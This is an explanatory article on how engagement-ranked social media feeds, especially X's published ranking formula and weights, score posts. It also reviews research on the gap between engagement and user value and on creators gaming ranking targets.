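# How ranking feeds by engagement opens recommender systems to manipulation

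## How a feed turns predicted behaviour into a ranking

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user. On social media and video platforms, it produces the feed, mostly posts and videos, that a person sees on opening the app. Early feeds showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. Most large platforms now rank by engagement, meaning recorded user behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, shares and replies. The software estimates how likely a user is to engage with a post in each of these ways, combines the estimates into one number, and puts the posts with the highest numbers at the top.

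Critics say this design makes a feed predictable, so people who want reach can work out what raises the ranking score and produce that, and the easiest things to produce are often provocation and fake activity. How well this criticism holds depends largely on how the score is calculated.

Much of the public detail about how feeds calculate rankings comes from Twitter, now X, which published part of its ranking code on 31 March 2023 and new code several times in 2026. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, described the 2023 code as a standard engagement predictor of the kind most major platforms use, and noted that no major platform had published its formula before. X is therefore a fair example of the method, though we can't infer YouTube's or TikTok's numbers from it.

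### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

The system first gathers a pool of candidate posts, because running a computationally demanding model on every post for every user is impractical. In its 2023 announcement, quoted in the blog post *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*, Twitter said it distilled roughly 500 million posts a day down to a handful. For someone who followed many accounts, about half the pool came from those accounts, according to Messing (2023) in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* A new user, or one who follows few people, soon runs out of such posts, and the system then fills the pool with posts from across the platform.

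X's current version splits this work between two programs. Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies the ones from accounts the user follows. Phoenix searches everything else. It converts the user's history of likes, replies and other actions into a list of numbers, converts each post into a similar list, and picks the posts whose numbers match best. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, based on an AI-assisted reading of X's August 2026 code, puts the pool at a few thousand posts. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from a blocked account or with a muted keyword.

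For each post still in the pool, a model then estimates the probability that this user will take each of a list of actions, such as liking, replying to or reposting it. The model learns to make these estimates from records of what users did with earlier posts, not from hand-written rules.

The system then multiplies each probability by a weight, a number that sets how much one predicted action adds to a post's score, and adds up the results:

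score = Σ (wᵢ × pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability that the user takes action *i* on the post, and wᵢ is the weight of that action. Unwelcome actions, such as reporting a post, have negative weights. The quantity a feed sorts by is its ranking objective, which in this design is the sum. Only the order of the scores matters, so if X doubled every weight, nobody's feed would change.

JOPR found that X's August 2026 code selects the top 50 posts and shows 35. It selects the extra 15 because a final check for things like spam and gore removes some posts after ranking.

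The user's scrolls, taps and replies become new data. The system uses recent actions to help decide which posts to fetch next time, and the company later trains its next model on the records. Early readers' reactions to a post also affect its prospects with later readers. Messing pointed out that in Twitter's system the first few minutes after posting strongly affected who saw a post afterwards, because live data on the post came to dominate the predictions about it.

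This loop makes it hard to infer a post's reach from its score. Twitter's 2023 code doubled the score of a paying subscriber's post for readers who did not follow the subscriber and quadrupled it for readers who did. Narayanan warned against assuming that this gave subscribers two to four times the audience. The gain could be smaller or larger, depending on the user and the post, and only Twitter could know how large it was.

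### A worked example with Twitter's 2023 weights

Sources give two different figures for the weight of a reply in Twitter's 2023 formula. Messing, writing within days of the release, reported that a like was worth half a repost, a reply 27 reposts, and a reply that the post's author then answered 75. These figures came from a readme file that Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, had found in the code. Allen thought the formula was very similar to Facebook's. Twitter kept the weights apart from the main code because it adjusted them often, and Narayanan noted that it had already updated the file once. Later listings, including Partridge (2026), *How the X (Twitter) Algorithm Works in 2026* and the online *Engagement Weight Calculator*, give a plain reply a weight of 13.5. Since that is 27 times the weight of a like, a source that gives the figure 27 may be comparing a reply with a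 like rather than with a repost.

This example uses two posts with invented probabilities. Post A is a nice photograph that many people will like and few will reply to. Post B is a contentious opinion.

| Action | Weight | A: probability | A: points | B: probability | B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.005 | 0.0675 | 0.03 | 0.405 |
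| **Score** | | | **0.1375** | | **0.43** |

Post B scores about three times as high as post A, and 94 per cent of its score comes from replies. Yet the model predicts that a thousand similar users would give A 125 likes, reposts and replies, and B only 70. The formula also ignores a reply's tone, so a furious reply adds as much as a grateful one. This is true both of the term for plain replies and of the term, left out of this example, for replies that the post's author then engages with.

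The negative weights work against this. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists −74 for negative feedback, such as tapping "not interested", and −369 for a report. If the model gives post B a 0.4 per cent chance of negative feedback, B loses 0.004 × 74 = 0.296 points and falls to 0.134, just below A. A 0.08 per cent chance of a report would have nearly the same effect. So the formula favours contentious posts only when they draw replies without also driving enough people to complain. How well it picks out those posts depends on how accurately the model predicts complaints.

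Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one particular viewer will act, and the sum does not count the likes or reports a post has already received. JOPR explained that one report therefore does not cancel 468 likes, a claim that spread after X published a later set of weights, with 0.5 for a like and −234 for a report. Reports are also far rarer than likes, so they need a much larger weight to affect the order at all. Mass reporting could still harm a post, because the reports may influence moderation or the training of the model.

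### X's code releases in 2026

On 10 January 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, promised to publish all the code that decides which posts and advertisements users see, and to do so again every four weeks. The code appeared on 20 January. According to the newsletter helloai, the old system relied on hundreds of signals that engineers built by hand. The new one relies mostly on a single transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots, which X adapted from the Grok-1 language model of Musk's company xAI. Its input is mainly the user's own engagement history.

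X still calculates a post's final score by multiplying the predicted probability of each action by a weight and adding the results (X, 2026). The documentation for its 15 May release lists fifteen predicted actions, from likes and replies to blocks and reports. The list includes dwell, or pausing on a post. Narayanan had praised the 2023 formula for apparently leaving dwell out, arguing that people can't help staring at things they would never choose to share.

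X's January release contained no numerical weights, trained model or training data (PPC Land, 2026), so readers could see that replies counted but not how much. In May, X added a small two-layer trained model that outsiders could run, but it is not the model that ranks real feeds.

The weights came out on 13 August. Social Media Today, drawing on work by the Business Insider reporter Truman Dickerson, gave the main ones:

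| Action | Twitter, later 2023 list | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| "Not interested" or similar | −74 | −43 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The largest positive weight in Social Media Today's list was 20, for copying a link to the post. Quoting a post or sending it in a direct message had a weight of 5, following the author 4, muting −59 and blocking −31. With the August weights, post A from the example would score 0.095 and post B 0.175. B still ranks higher, but a 0.19 per cent chance of "not interested" would now lower its score to A's. This comparison is only rough, because a different model produces the probabilities, possibly on a different scale.

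According to JOPR, the August model makes about sixty predictions for each post. Some are amounts, such as how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post, and each predicted second has a weight of 0.004.

The values have kept changing. The newest release, in early December 2026, sets a like at 0.708 and "not interested" at −55.72, according to the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, a user who goes through every release with an AI model. Mick lists five values for "not interested" since August, each more negative than the one before.

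Engineers use "weights" for the numbers in a ranking formula and also for the millions or billions of internal numbers that a neural network learns in training. X published the weights in its ranking formula but not the learned numbers inside its production model, which determine the probability each post gets. *What's missing* (2026), an unsigned guide to the August code, also lists as missing the search indexes, the instructions for the AI classifiers that label posts, the advertising auction, and several cutoffs that X had replaced with a dummy value.

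These gaps matter more than the amount of published code suggests. Narayanan argued that data are more important than code, because different algorithms behave much alike if they learn from the same data, while one algorithm behaves quite differently on different data. A programmer made the same complaint to Fortune about the first release, calling it "all hat and no cattle" without the trained models (Robison, 2023).

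*Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a commentary from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that political leanings once visible in the code are now inside the trained model, which has learned to favour whatever drew reactions in the past. That is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it from the published files, which let them check how X adds up its predictions but not the predictions themselves.

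### Why many signals still make one target

The score is a single target, even though it has sixty ingredients. After the January release, PPC Land told marketers that attempts to game particular signals (to raise a post's score without making the post more valuable to users) would probably bring diminishing returns. It also said, correctly, that they could no longer optimise for one metric such as clicks, but this gives less protection against gaming than it seems to.

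If someone changes a post and each predicted probability shifts by Δpᵢ, the score changes by Σ (wᵢ × Δpᵢ). If that total is positive, the post moves up, regardless of which action supplied the gain. The weights determine how large a rise in one probability is needed to match a rise in another. In the example, post A needs another 0.2925 points to draw level with post B. Its author could get them by raising the chance of a like from 10 per cent to 68.5 per cent, which is nearly impossible, or by raising the chance of a reply from 0.5 per cent to about 2.7 per cent, which a rude last sentence might do. An author who only wants reach will choose whichever is easiest. Each signal added to the sum gives authors another way to raise the score, and a post doesn't have to do well on all of them.

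Under a rule with several separate hurdles, unlike a sum, strength on one measure could not make up for weakness on another. Feeds do contain some hurdles of this kind. If X's filters class a post as spam, it disappears no matter how many replies the model predicts. A negative weight is weaker, because enough predicted replies can outweigh it. X has also begun to block particular ways of gaining rank. Its code now has a label for posts that push people to reply, and according to X's description, predicted replies will not count towards the rank of a post with that label. Mick could not confirm that this is live, because one switch is missing from the public code. Even if it is, everything else in the sum still counts towards the post's rank.

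The claim needs two qualifications. One is that every viewer gets separate predictions, so a post has as many scores as it has potential readers, and an author is really trying to raise the sum across a whole audience. The other is that X adjusts the scores after adding them up. JOPR describes several such adjustments:

- A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent of its score, a third 43.75 per cent, and so on down to a floor of 25 per cent.
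- X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75.
- One post from a small account can get a lift to around the fifteenth place.
- A final step trades some score for variety, so that the feed does not fill up with near-identical posts.

The post with the highest sum therefore doesn't always rank first. But most of these steps depend on who posted, how often, or what else is in the feed, so when an author chooses between two versions of the same post, the one with the higher sum is nearly always more likely to rank higher.

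### The score and the company's own goals

X sells advertising and earns nothing directly from replies. Messing explained that engaging posts keep people logged in, that people who stay see more advertisements, and that their activity gives the company data for choosing better ones. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute says companies try to raise session length, engagement and return visits per day in this way because these figures represent attention that advertisers will buy.

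The formula only adds up predictions of what one person will do with one post, so it doesn't include session length or return visits. Companies use experiments to connect the formula to those outcomes. They change a weight for some users, compare those users with the rest, and keep the change if the metrics they care about improve. Those metrics don't have to be financial. Messing found in Twitter's 2023 code that the company had sent its testing platform measurements of Musk's own experience on the site, along with similar measurements for lists of prominent Democrats and Republicans.

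A post that collects angry replies and makes people close the app has a high score but is bad for business. This matters for the critics' argument because it gives companies their own reason to resist gaming. That reason makes sense of large negative weights and of changing the weights every few weeks. Because a post's score can differ from its value to the business, it is also hard to infer a company's intentions from a weight. Social Media Today read the 20 points for a copied link as a sign that X wants people to spread its posts elsewhere. JOPR said that copying a link takes more effort than a like and happens rarely enough to need a large multiplier.

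Meta describes Facebook's goal as showing people posts that they "find valuable". No platform can directly measure what users value each time they scroll, so a ranking formula has to use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. The usual proxy is predicted engagement, because platforms record enormous amounts of behaviour at almost no cost.

### The argument in five premises

The case against engagement ranking is easier to test in separate steps:

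1. Feeds rank posts by one score, which they build from predicted behaviour.
2. That score differs from what users value.
3. People who post can learn what raises the score.
4. Provocation or fakery raises it more cheaply than quality does.
5. The feed therefore rewards manipulation and division.

X's published code establishes the first step for X, apart from the filters and the later adjustments. By Narayanan's account the method is standard, so the step also holds for most of X's large competitors. The formula can't establish the second step, because it contains no measure of value to compare with the score. The third step isn't trivial even though anyone can now download the weights, because the weights change and the model that supplies the probabilities is still private.

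The fourth claim is about downsides, which also don't appear in any formula. It has some support from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who wrote in a post quoted by 404 Media that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to users seeing "ragebait", and that X had since changed how the predictor works.

The conclusion in the fifth step does not follow from the other four steps alone. It also requires that nothing else in the system cancels the advantage, and in the worked example a 0.4 per cent chance of an annoyed tap was enough to cancel it. Whether real penalties are large enough to do the same, and whether the model predicts the annoyance, are empirical questions.

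## Why engagement differs from what users value

A ranking score built from predicted behaviour is a proxy for what users value and, like any proxy, contains some error. The critics' second premise is that the gap between engagement and value is large enough to matter, and that sorting a feed by engagement tends to favour the items for which the gap is widest. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) describe recommender systems as predicting clicks when the people who build them hope to learn preferences.

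### Goodhart's law and four ways a proxy fails

In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The best-known version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. Neither version explains why the measure fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms, all of which can occur in a feed.

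The simplest kind of gap between engagement and value, called regressional, requires only noise. Suppose a post's score is its value to the user plus a random error, and that both follow bell curves of equal width. A post that scores four points above average is then, on average, only two points better than average. The other two points come from error, as when the system predicts interest from a video someone left playing while they cooked. Feeds show only a small share of the posts they consider. X, for example, picks about 50 from a pool of a few thousand. If a feed took the top 1 per cent by score, its posts would be about 1.9 standard deviations (SD, a measure of spread) better than the pool average, compared with 2.7 SD if the score measured value perfectly.

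Despite that loss, the highest-scoring post is still the best bet if huge errors are rare enough. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the danger comes from gaps between measure and goal that have a long tail, where very large errors are rare but not negligible. Pushing the measure higher can then become useless or harmful, which they call the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a benign form, so the law doesn't always hold.

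Extremal failure happens when a proxy tracks the goal in the ordinary range but not at extreme values. Someone who watches ten minutes of cookery videos probably likes them more than someone who watches one minute, but someone who watches for five hours may just be unable to sleep. Facebook found something similar in 2020, when it compared the reach of posts with survey answers on whether they were good or bad for the world. Posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2 per cent, were more likely than average to be rated "bad for the world" and less likely to be rated "good for the world". The finding appears in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which came out of a workshop with people from seven large platforms.

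A proxy can also track a goal without causing it. People who enjoy a channel watch a lot of it, so watch time is a sign of enjoyment. But if the platform switches on autoplay, watch time goes up even though the videos are no better. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes this causal failure, in which the link between proxy and goal is not causal, so changing one may not affect the other.

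Adversarial failure involves other people with aims of their own. For example, a page owner who knows that comments raise a post's rank may ask for comments they have no interest in reading. The next section covers how creators learn to do this. But noise and autoplay would make engagement differ from what users value even if everyone who posted were honest.

### A user with two selves

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a platform that wants users to be happy but can only see what they do. They open with the analogy of a party host whose guest empties a bowl of crisps. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away, but a host who judges by behaviour will refill it.

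The user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and looks at items one at a time. Each item has a probability *p* of catching the impulsive self, in which case the user moves on to the next item without deciding anything. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value *v* from each item while it is still interested, and after each item its interest continues with probability *q*. The time spent on an item would have been worth *W* elsewhere. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing how visits usually go.

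A session therefore has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The wanted part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W. The unwanted part lasts p/(1 − p) items, and each costs W:

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away. To see what this implies, take one-minute videos with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and let only *p* change:

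| Probability *p* of catching the impulsive self | Minutes watched | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that tried increasingly "moreish" videos (the paper's word) would see watch time double while the user's benefit fell to zero. If the videos became slightly more moreish than that, the user would abruptly quit. Kleinberg and his co-authors prove that, in general, when content varies only in how moreish it is, the level that maximizes engagement leaves the user with zero benefit.

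Real content rarely varies in only one way, and gripping videos are often better videos too. If *v* rises along with *p* in the example (v = 2 + p), watch time and benefit rise together until the session lasts about 6.2 minutes. After that, watch time keeps rising to a peak of about 14.5 minutes, while the benefit falls back to zero. So engagement is a good guide to benefit over only part of the range. The paper also proves that maximising engagement does little harm if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Maximising engagement fails when the most engaging content is more moreish than the best content, or when it holds people's interest for longer but gives them less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done.

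The platform can't tell from session length alone which case it is in, because a longer session could come from a higher *q* or a higher *p*. It needs other evidence. For example, if many people leave as soon as the feed suggests a break, they were probably watching on impulse.

All this is theory. It assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones, though whether they are is the hardest question. It may also be too optimistic in assuming that people can accurately forecast what a visit will be worth, since someone who can't might keep returning even though the visits leave them worse off.

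### What a click leaves out

Engagement can differ from what users value even when their impulses don't conflict with their considered preferences. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024), users always choose whatever they like best at that moment, and ranking by engagement still serves them badly.

In one model, a platform shows two items at a time, and the user picks one or does something else, which is worth zero on average. A popular item is worth 1 on average to every user. A niche item is worth zero on average across all users, but a small fraction love it and the rest would rather do something else. If one user in 100 is an enthusiast, a niche item is worth 99 to that user and −1 to the others. Each choice also includes some random variation in taste.

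Engagement here means picking either of the two items shown, and a pick counts once whether the user is mildly pleased or delighted. When both items are popular, users pick one about 84 per cent of the time. Replacing one with a niche item lowers that to about 76 per cent for most users, and can raise it to at most 100 per cent for enthusiasts, however much they gain. Besbes and his co-authors prove that if enthusiasts are rare enough, the policy that maximises engagement never shows a niche item, so the platform never finds out who the enthusiasts are.

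The proposed remedy is to start with one popular item and one niche item. After each choice, the platform updates its estimate of how likely the user is to be an enthusiast, and it switches to two popular items once the estimate drops below its starting value. When enthusiasts are very rare, a single failure to pick the niche item triggers the switch. For a platform that optimises only for the present screen, the remedy lowers engagement by 10.6 per cent and raises users' utility, the value they get, by 29.3 per cent. For a platform that gives great weight to the future, it lowers engagement by 0.011 per cent and raises utility by 53.7 per cent.

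Those figures are averages, and nearly all of the gain goes to the few enthusiasts. Everyone else loses slightly while they are shown niche items. So 54 per cent is not an estimate for any real feed. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations in which the platform didn't know the values in advance and tastes varied more smoothly. A simple policy that tested both types and then committed to one still produced large gains and reduced engagement only slightly, though engagement and utility conflicted only when few users liked niche items.

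The remedy uses only clicks, without surveying users or measuring their utility. Some of the gap between engagement and value may therefore come from using behavioural data too greedily, and platforms could narrow it while still using that data.

### Evidence on habit and considered preference

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they want, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. Experiments that got people to stop using social media suggest the two can differ. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that participants did not appear less happy afterwards, and some appeared happier. But participants gave up whole platforms, so the experiments can't separate the effect of ranking from the effects of everything else people do there.

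Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested whether quick choices contain a bias that slower ones don't. They asked people online to choose four films from a list of recommendations, and randomly attached names that suggested the recommender's race and gender. Some people had 15 minutes and a less stressful clock, while others had five minutes and a countdown in milliseconds.

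In the first experiment, with 981 people, those with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if its recommender seemed to belong to their own group. For those in a hurry, the difference was 3.1 points. The researchers then trained one ranking program on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones. The first ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the others, and the second ranked them about one place higher.

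A second experiment, with 753 white men, did not reproduce the difference in choices. The own-group preference was 0.8 points without the rush and 0.5 with it, and neither was statistically significant. The programs trained on these choices still showed the expected pattern, at 1.9 and 3.3 places. In a trial registration also titled *Automating Automaticity*, Agan (2025) planned a larger rerun with two samples of 1,600 white men, one including a rushed group given only one minute. Agan's stated reason was that nobody knows how fast people must go before they choose automatically. The registration, last updated in July 2025, has no results.

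The same team also audited Facebook. Over Zoom, 662 American users shared their screens while an assistant recorded the first 60 posts in their News Feed, and the users rated how much they wanted to see each post that came from a person. Among posts with equal ratings, those from people of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher. Among 200 users in India, posts from people of the user's own religion, Hindu or Muslim, appeared 1.11 places higher. The researchers detected no such difference in People You May Know, the feature that suggests new friends. This contrast fits the idea that News Feed had learned from users' reflexive reactions, because users in a separate survey said they put more thought into choosing friends than into reacting to posts.

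For 104 of the Americans, the team also recorded recent likes, other reactions and comments. People of the user's own race had written 44.7 per cent of the ten posts these users most wanted to see, 50.5 per cent of the first ten posts in their feeds, and 59.9 per cent of the last ten posts they had reacted to or commented on.

Those three numbers fall in the order the theory predicts, which is the most persuasive part of the study. The comparison between the two features is weaker because they differ in many ways besides speed, and because users rated how familiar each suggested friend was, not how much they wanted to connect. Users may also have given ratings that sounded fairer than what they felt, although none of the 50 whom the researchers asked guessed that the study was about race. A shift of about one place in 60 is small, and users' ratings did correlate with the order of the feed.

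In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied 20 American social media users aged 18 to 24. Each had one minute to react as they normally would to a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts from the same categories, based on how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources, but did not engage with them more.

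This contrast partly reflects how the researchers chose participants. They kept only people who had engaged with low-quality news and then given that category one coin or none. Four of the 38 people who passed the other checks didn't show this gap, so the researchers excluded them. Because a single reaction could be enough to qualify and the sample was small, we can't infer how common the gap is among young adults.

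In interviews, the same 20 people arranged posts from a set of 15 into an ideal feed for an invented character, such as a young conservative. Their feeds overlapped less with a ranking by total engagement than randomly ordered feeds did, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The invented characters were meant to keep people from trying to look good, but people may be stricter when designing a feed for someone else than when choosing for themselves. Audits that ask X users about their own timelines avoid this problem and are discussed later with the evidence on amplification.

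Companies have their own evidence that engagement differs from quality. Many participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had found that posts with higher predicted engagement got lower quality scores. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like them. Correlations like these can mislead if the data cover only posts that users saw. A feed that ranks by both engagement and quality will show a poor post only if it is very engaging, so the two can be negatively correlated among displayed posts even if they are unrelated among all the posts available. The participants still thought the negative relationship was real. But these quality scores usually come from raters or software, and a user may enjoy a post that both would score poorly.

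### The case for trusting behaviour

Platforms use behaviour partly because it is profitable and partly because it is plentiful. A user who reads every post about gardening gives the platform plenty of evidence without filling in a survey. Surveys produce orders of magnitude less data, so a company has to predict the answers that most users never give. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers, so the predictions account for about 4 per cent of the variation.

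Survey answers also depend on the wording. People respond differently to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?", and most ratings on five-point scales are fours and fives. Some answers are aspirational, since endorsing a fact-checking site takes less time than reading one. Companies also choose the questions. According to former employees, Facebook picked "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. A survey score is still a proxy for what users value, so Goodhart's law applies to it as well.

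Ranking by engagement also seems to give people something they come back for. Several platforms have kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for long periods. These users spent substantially less time on the platform and returned less often, and the effects lasted for months or years. When Facebook tried this in 2020, time on the site fell by 20 per cent on average over three months. The normal feeds also used quality measures and many other factors, so the comparison isn't purely between engagement and recency. In the two-selves model, less time on a site could be a good sign. The fall in return visits is harder to explain this way, because people who felt better off spending less time there should have been at least as willing to come back.

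But revealed preferences are less reliable than the name suggests. Meta let people hide like counts, and an internal company document from 2021, which later came up in a court case, described the results. When users had to turn the setting on themselves, 0.72 per cent did so, but 35 per cent left it on when it was the default. If behaviour simply revealed what people wanted, the default would have made little difference.

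Neither what people say nor what they do settles what they want, and Agan and colleagues concede that there is no definitive way to know. A person who asks for documentaries but watches comedies may lack willpower, or may have misjudged what they would need when tired. The case against ranking by engagement is stronger when people regret the behaviour themselves than when only an outside observer disapproves.

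Workshop participants said that actions which take effort or show clear intent, such as writing a long comment or following an account, are usually better predictors of whether someone will keep using a platform than a quick like is. In 2012 YouTube began ranking videos by a combination of clicks and watch time instead of clicks alone. YouTube says that clicks fell at first, but that more people kept coming back in the long run.

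### Retention over months

Retention measures whether people keep choosing to use a platform. Companies usually track it by counting sessions, or daily and monthly active users. In the two-selves model, retention is more informative than session length because the reflective self decides whether to open the app, and the impulsive self takes over only once it is open. A user whose visits have become worthless therefore stops coming. Longer sessions and fewer visitors together suggest that the content has become more moreish and less valuable.

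Two company experiments support the idea that engagement differs from what users value. Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality measures, and dropping the measures against clickbait and "ad farms" had the biggest effect. After a month these users saw about 0.4 per cent more posts and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube lowered the rank of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, and watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks. After three months it had recovered and was higher than among users without the change. Platforms typically test a feature for only one or two weeks before launching it, and such short tests would probably have favoured the wrong ranking in both cases.

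Retention is hard to target directly, though. A company needs many large experiments, each lasting months, to learn which weights maximise it, and can test only a small share of the possible combinations. Past data are more plentiful, but people who reply a lot differ from people who don't in other ways that may also affect retention. Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to solve this, so even a company that wants people to be glad they came still ranks mainly by predicted engagement.

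People also return to an app for reasons other than benefit. A notification or a link from a friend can bring them in before they have considered whether they want to be there. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that habit, which the basic model also leaves out, may play a major part in overuse. Others stay because their friends or customers are there, and would stay even if the feed were often badly ranked.

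Retention also doesn't measure harm to other people. A user may happily return every day to posts that mislead them about their neighbours, and that user's activity won't show the harm to the neighbours. Checking retention against well-being is also difficult, because ranking changes typically move broad measures such as life satisfaction by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months, too little for most experiments to detect. When Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major ranking change in 2018, it found no difference in general well-being between those who had the new ranking and those who had gone without it for six months.

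## Why creators can game a fixed ranking target

The case against engagement ranking depends partly on two premises: creators can learn what raises a post's score, and provocation or fakery raises it with less effort than quality does. A platform can check how well engagement tracks value only on the posts it already has. Once creators know what the platform rewards, they can make posts that get high engagement but have little value, so the gap between engagement and value may widen after the ranking starts.

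### Learning the target by copying winners

Creators can game the ranking without seeing its formula. Anyone who posts regularly can see how many people each post reached, try a different opening next time, and keep whichever did better. They can also copy other people's most successful posts. Only some features of a successful post helped it, but someone who copies all of them will usually pick up the ones that mattered.

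Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) tested this with search results in *Competitive Retrieval*. They had 84 students write texts of up to 150 words and compete for the top place in rankings without knowing how the rankings worked. Each game had one topic, three search queries about it and five entrants. Two or three entrants were students and the rest were bots. Between the ten rounds, students saw everyone's texts and ranks and could revise their own texts. Better ranks earned them bonus marks.

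The students' texts became more like the winning texts. When a text lost for at least four rounds and then won, its length, vocabulary and other measurable features had mostly been moving closer to those of the winners. Some students could use AI tools, and 24 of the 44 prompts they shared with the researchers included a winning text from the previous round. Earlier theory, which Nachimovsky and colleagues summarise, supports copying past winners because it limits how badly a choice can turn out for a writer who doesn't know the ranking function.

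People can learn a hidden target quickly, at least when they can see the whole ranking. Creators on a social platform see only view counts, and every viewer gets a different feed, so they probably learn more slowly. The ranking method also mattered. About two-thirds of the winning texts won all three of their queries when the ranker combined nine features, such as length and word overlap, but fewer than 9 per cent did when the ranker was a neural network. So when a neural network does the ranking, as it does on X, a trick that works on one audience may fail on another.

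The experiment gives the fourth premise much less support. Although the students were competing hard for rank, most raters judged 85 per cent of the texts written without AI tools to be valid, and 89 per cent of those written with them. They judged fewer than one in ten to be stuffed with keywords, and almost none to be spam. But the organisers had warned the students about keyword stuffing, and students on a course have less reason to write rubbish than someone who earns money from views.

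*Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), an audit of Reddit's r/popular feed, describes YouTube creators as trying "blindly" to appease the algorithm. *After One-Click Video* (2026) describes a more calculating group, who make videos for traffic and revenue and study what the algorithm promotes. They focus on trial viewings, the first showings a platform uses to decide whether to show a video to more people. Viewers start with the cover and the first three seconds, so those are obvious places to put effort.

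A trial is informative only as long as poor videos tend to fail it. In a toy model from *After One-Click Video*, the amount of new content triples, and all the added videos are mass-produced to just pass the trial. Good content then makes up only about 7 per cent of the top pool. This figure depends mostly on the assumption that every added video passes, so it isn't a forecast.

### A model of quality and gaming

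Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who can do two things to raise engagement. They can invest in quality, *q*, for example by checking facts, or they can use gaming tricks, *g*, such as making a post more offensive or sensational. In the version based on Twitter:

engagement = q + g

cost to the creator = q + γg

utility to the user = q − g/t + α

A unit of quality takes 1 unit of effort to produce, and a unit of gaming takes γ (gamma). The user's tolerance for gaming is *t*, and α (alpha) is the utility the user gets from a post that took no effort. Users refuse any post that would give them negative utility, and the platform doesn't recommend it to them.

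Immorlica and colleagues set γ below 1, which makes gaming the easier way to raise engagement. They assume this fourth premise rather than prove it, and the model is useful for working out what happens if it is true.

Being recommended is worth 1 to a creator, so nobody will spend more than 1 on a post. Suppose a creator spends exactly that, with γ = 0.1, t = 2 and α = 1:

| Strategy | Quality *q* | Gaming *g* | Engagement | User's utility |
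|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A little gaming | 0.8 | 2 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Most engaging post the user accepts | 0.67 | 3.33 | 4 | 0 |
| Gaming only | 0 | 10 | 10 | −4 (user refuses) |

By moving a third of the budget from quality to gaming, the creator quadruples engagement and eliminates the user's entire gain. The creator still spends some of the budget on quality, because without it the user would reject a post with that much gaming. Even a post with two units of gaming and no quality, which costs only 0.2, gets twice the engagement of the best honest post.

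The same equations apply to the two-selves model from the previous section. In that model, gaming is whatever makes a video moreish, and quality is whatever keeps the reflective self interested.

### What happens when creators compete

To predict what creators will do, Immorlica and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no creator could do better by changing only their own strategy. If a creator always made the same post, a rival could take the whole audience with a slightly more engaging one, so in equilibrium creators vary their effort at random. With two creators and the numbers above, each puts in an amount of effort between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, and the platform shows the more engaging post.

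Posts that cost less than 0.2 then contain only gaming. In posts that cost more, q = g/2 − 1, so quality and gaming rise together. This happens because users accept more gaming only if they get more quality with it, and the most ambitious creators supply both. The pattern provably holds whenever gaming costs something and all users have the same tolerance for it. If tolerance varies, creators aim at different groups of users, and the proof covers only posts aimed at the same group.

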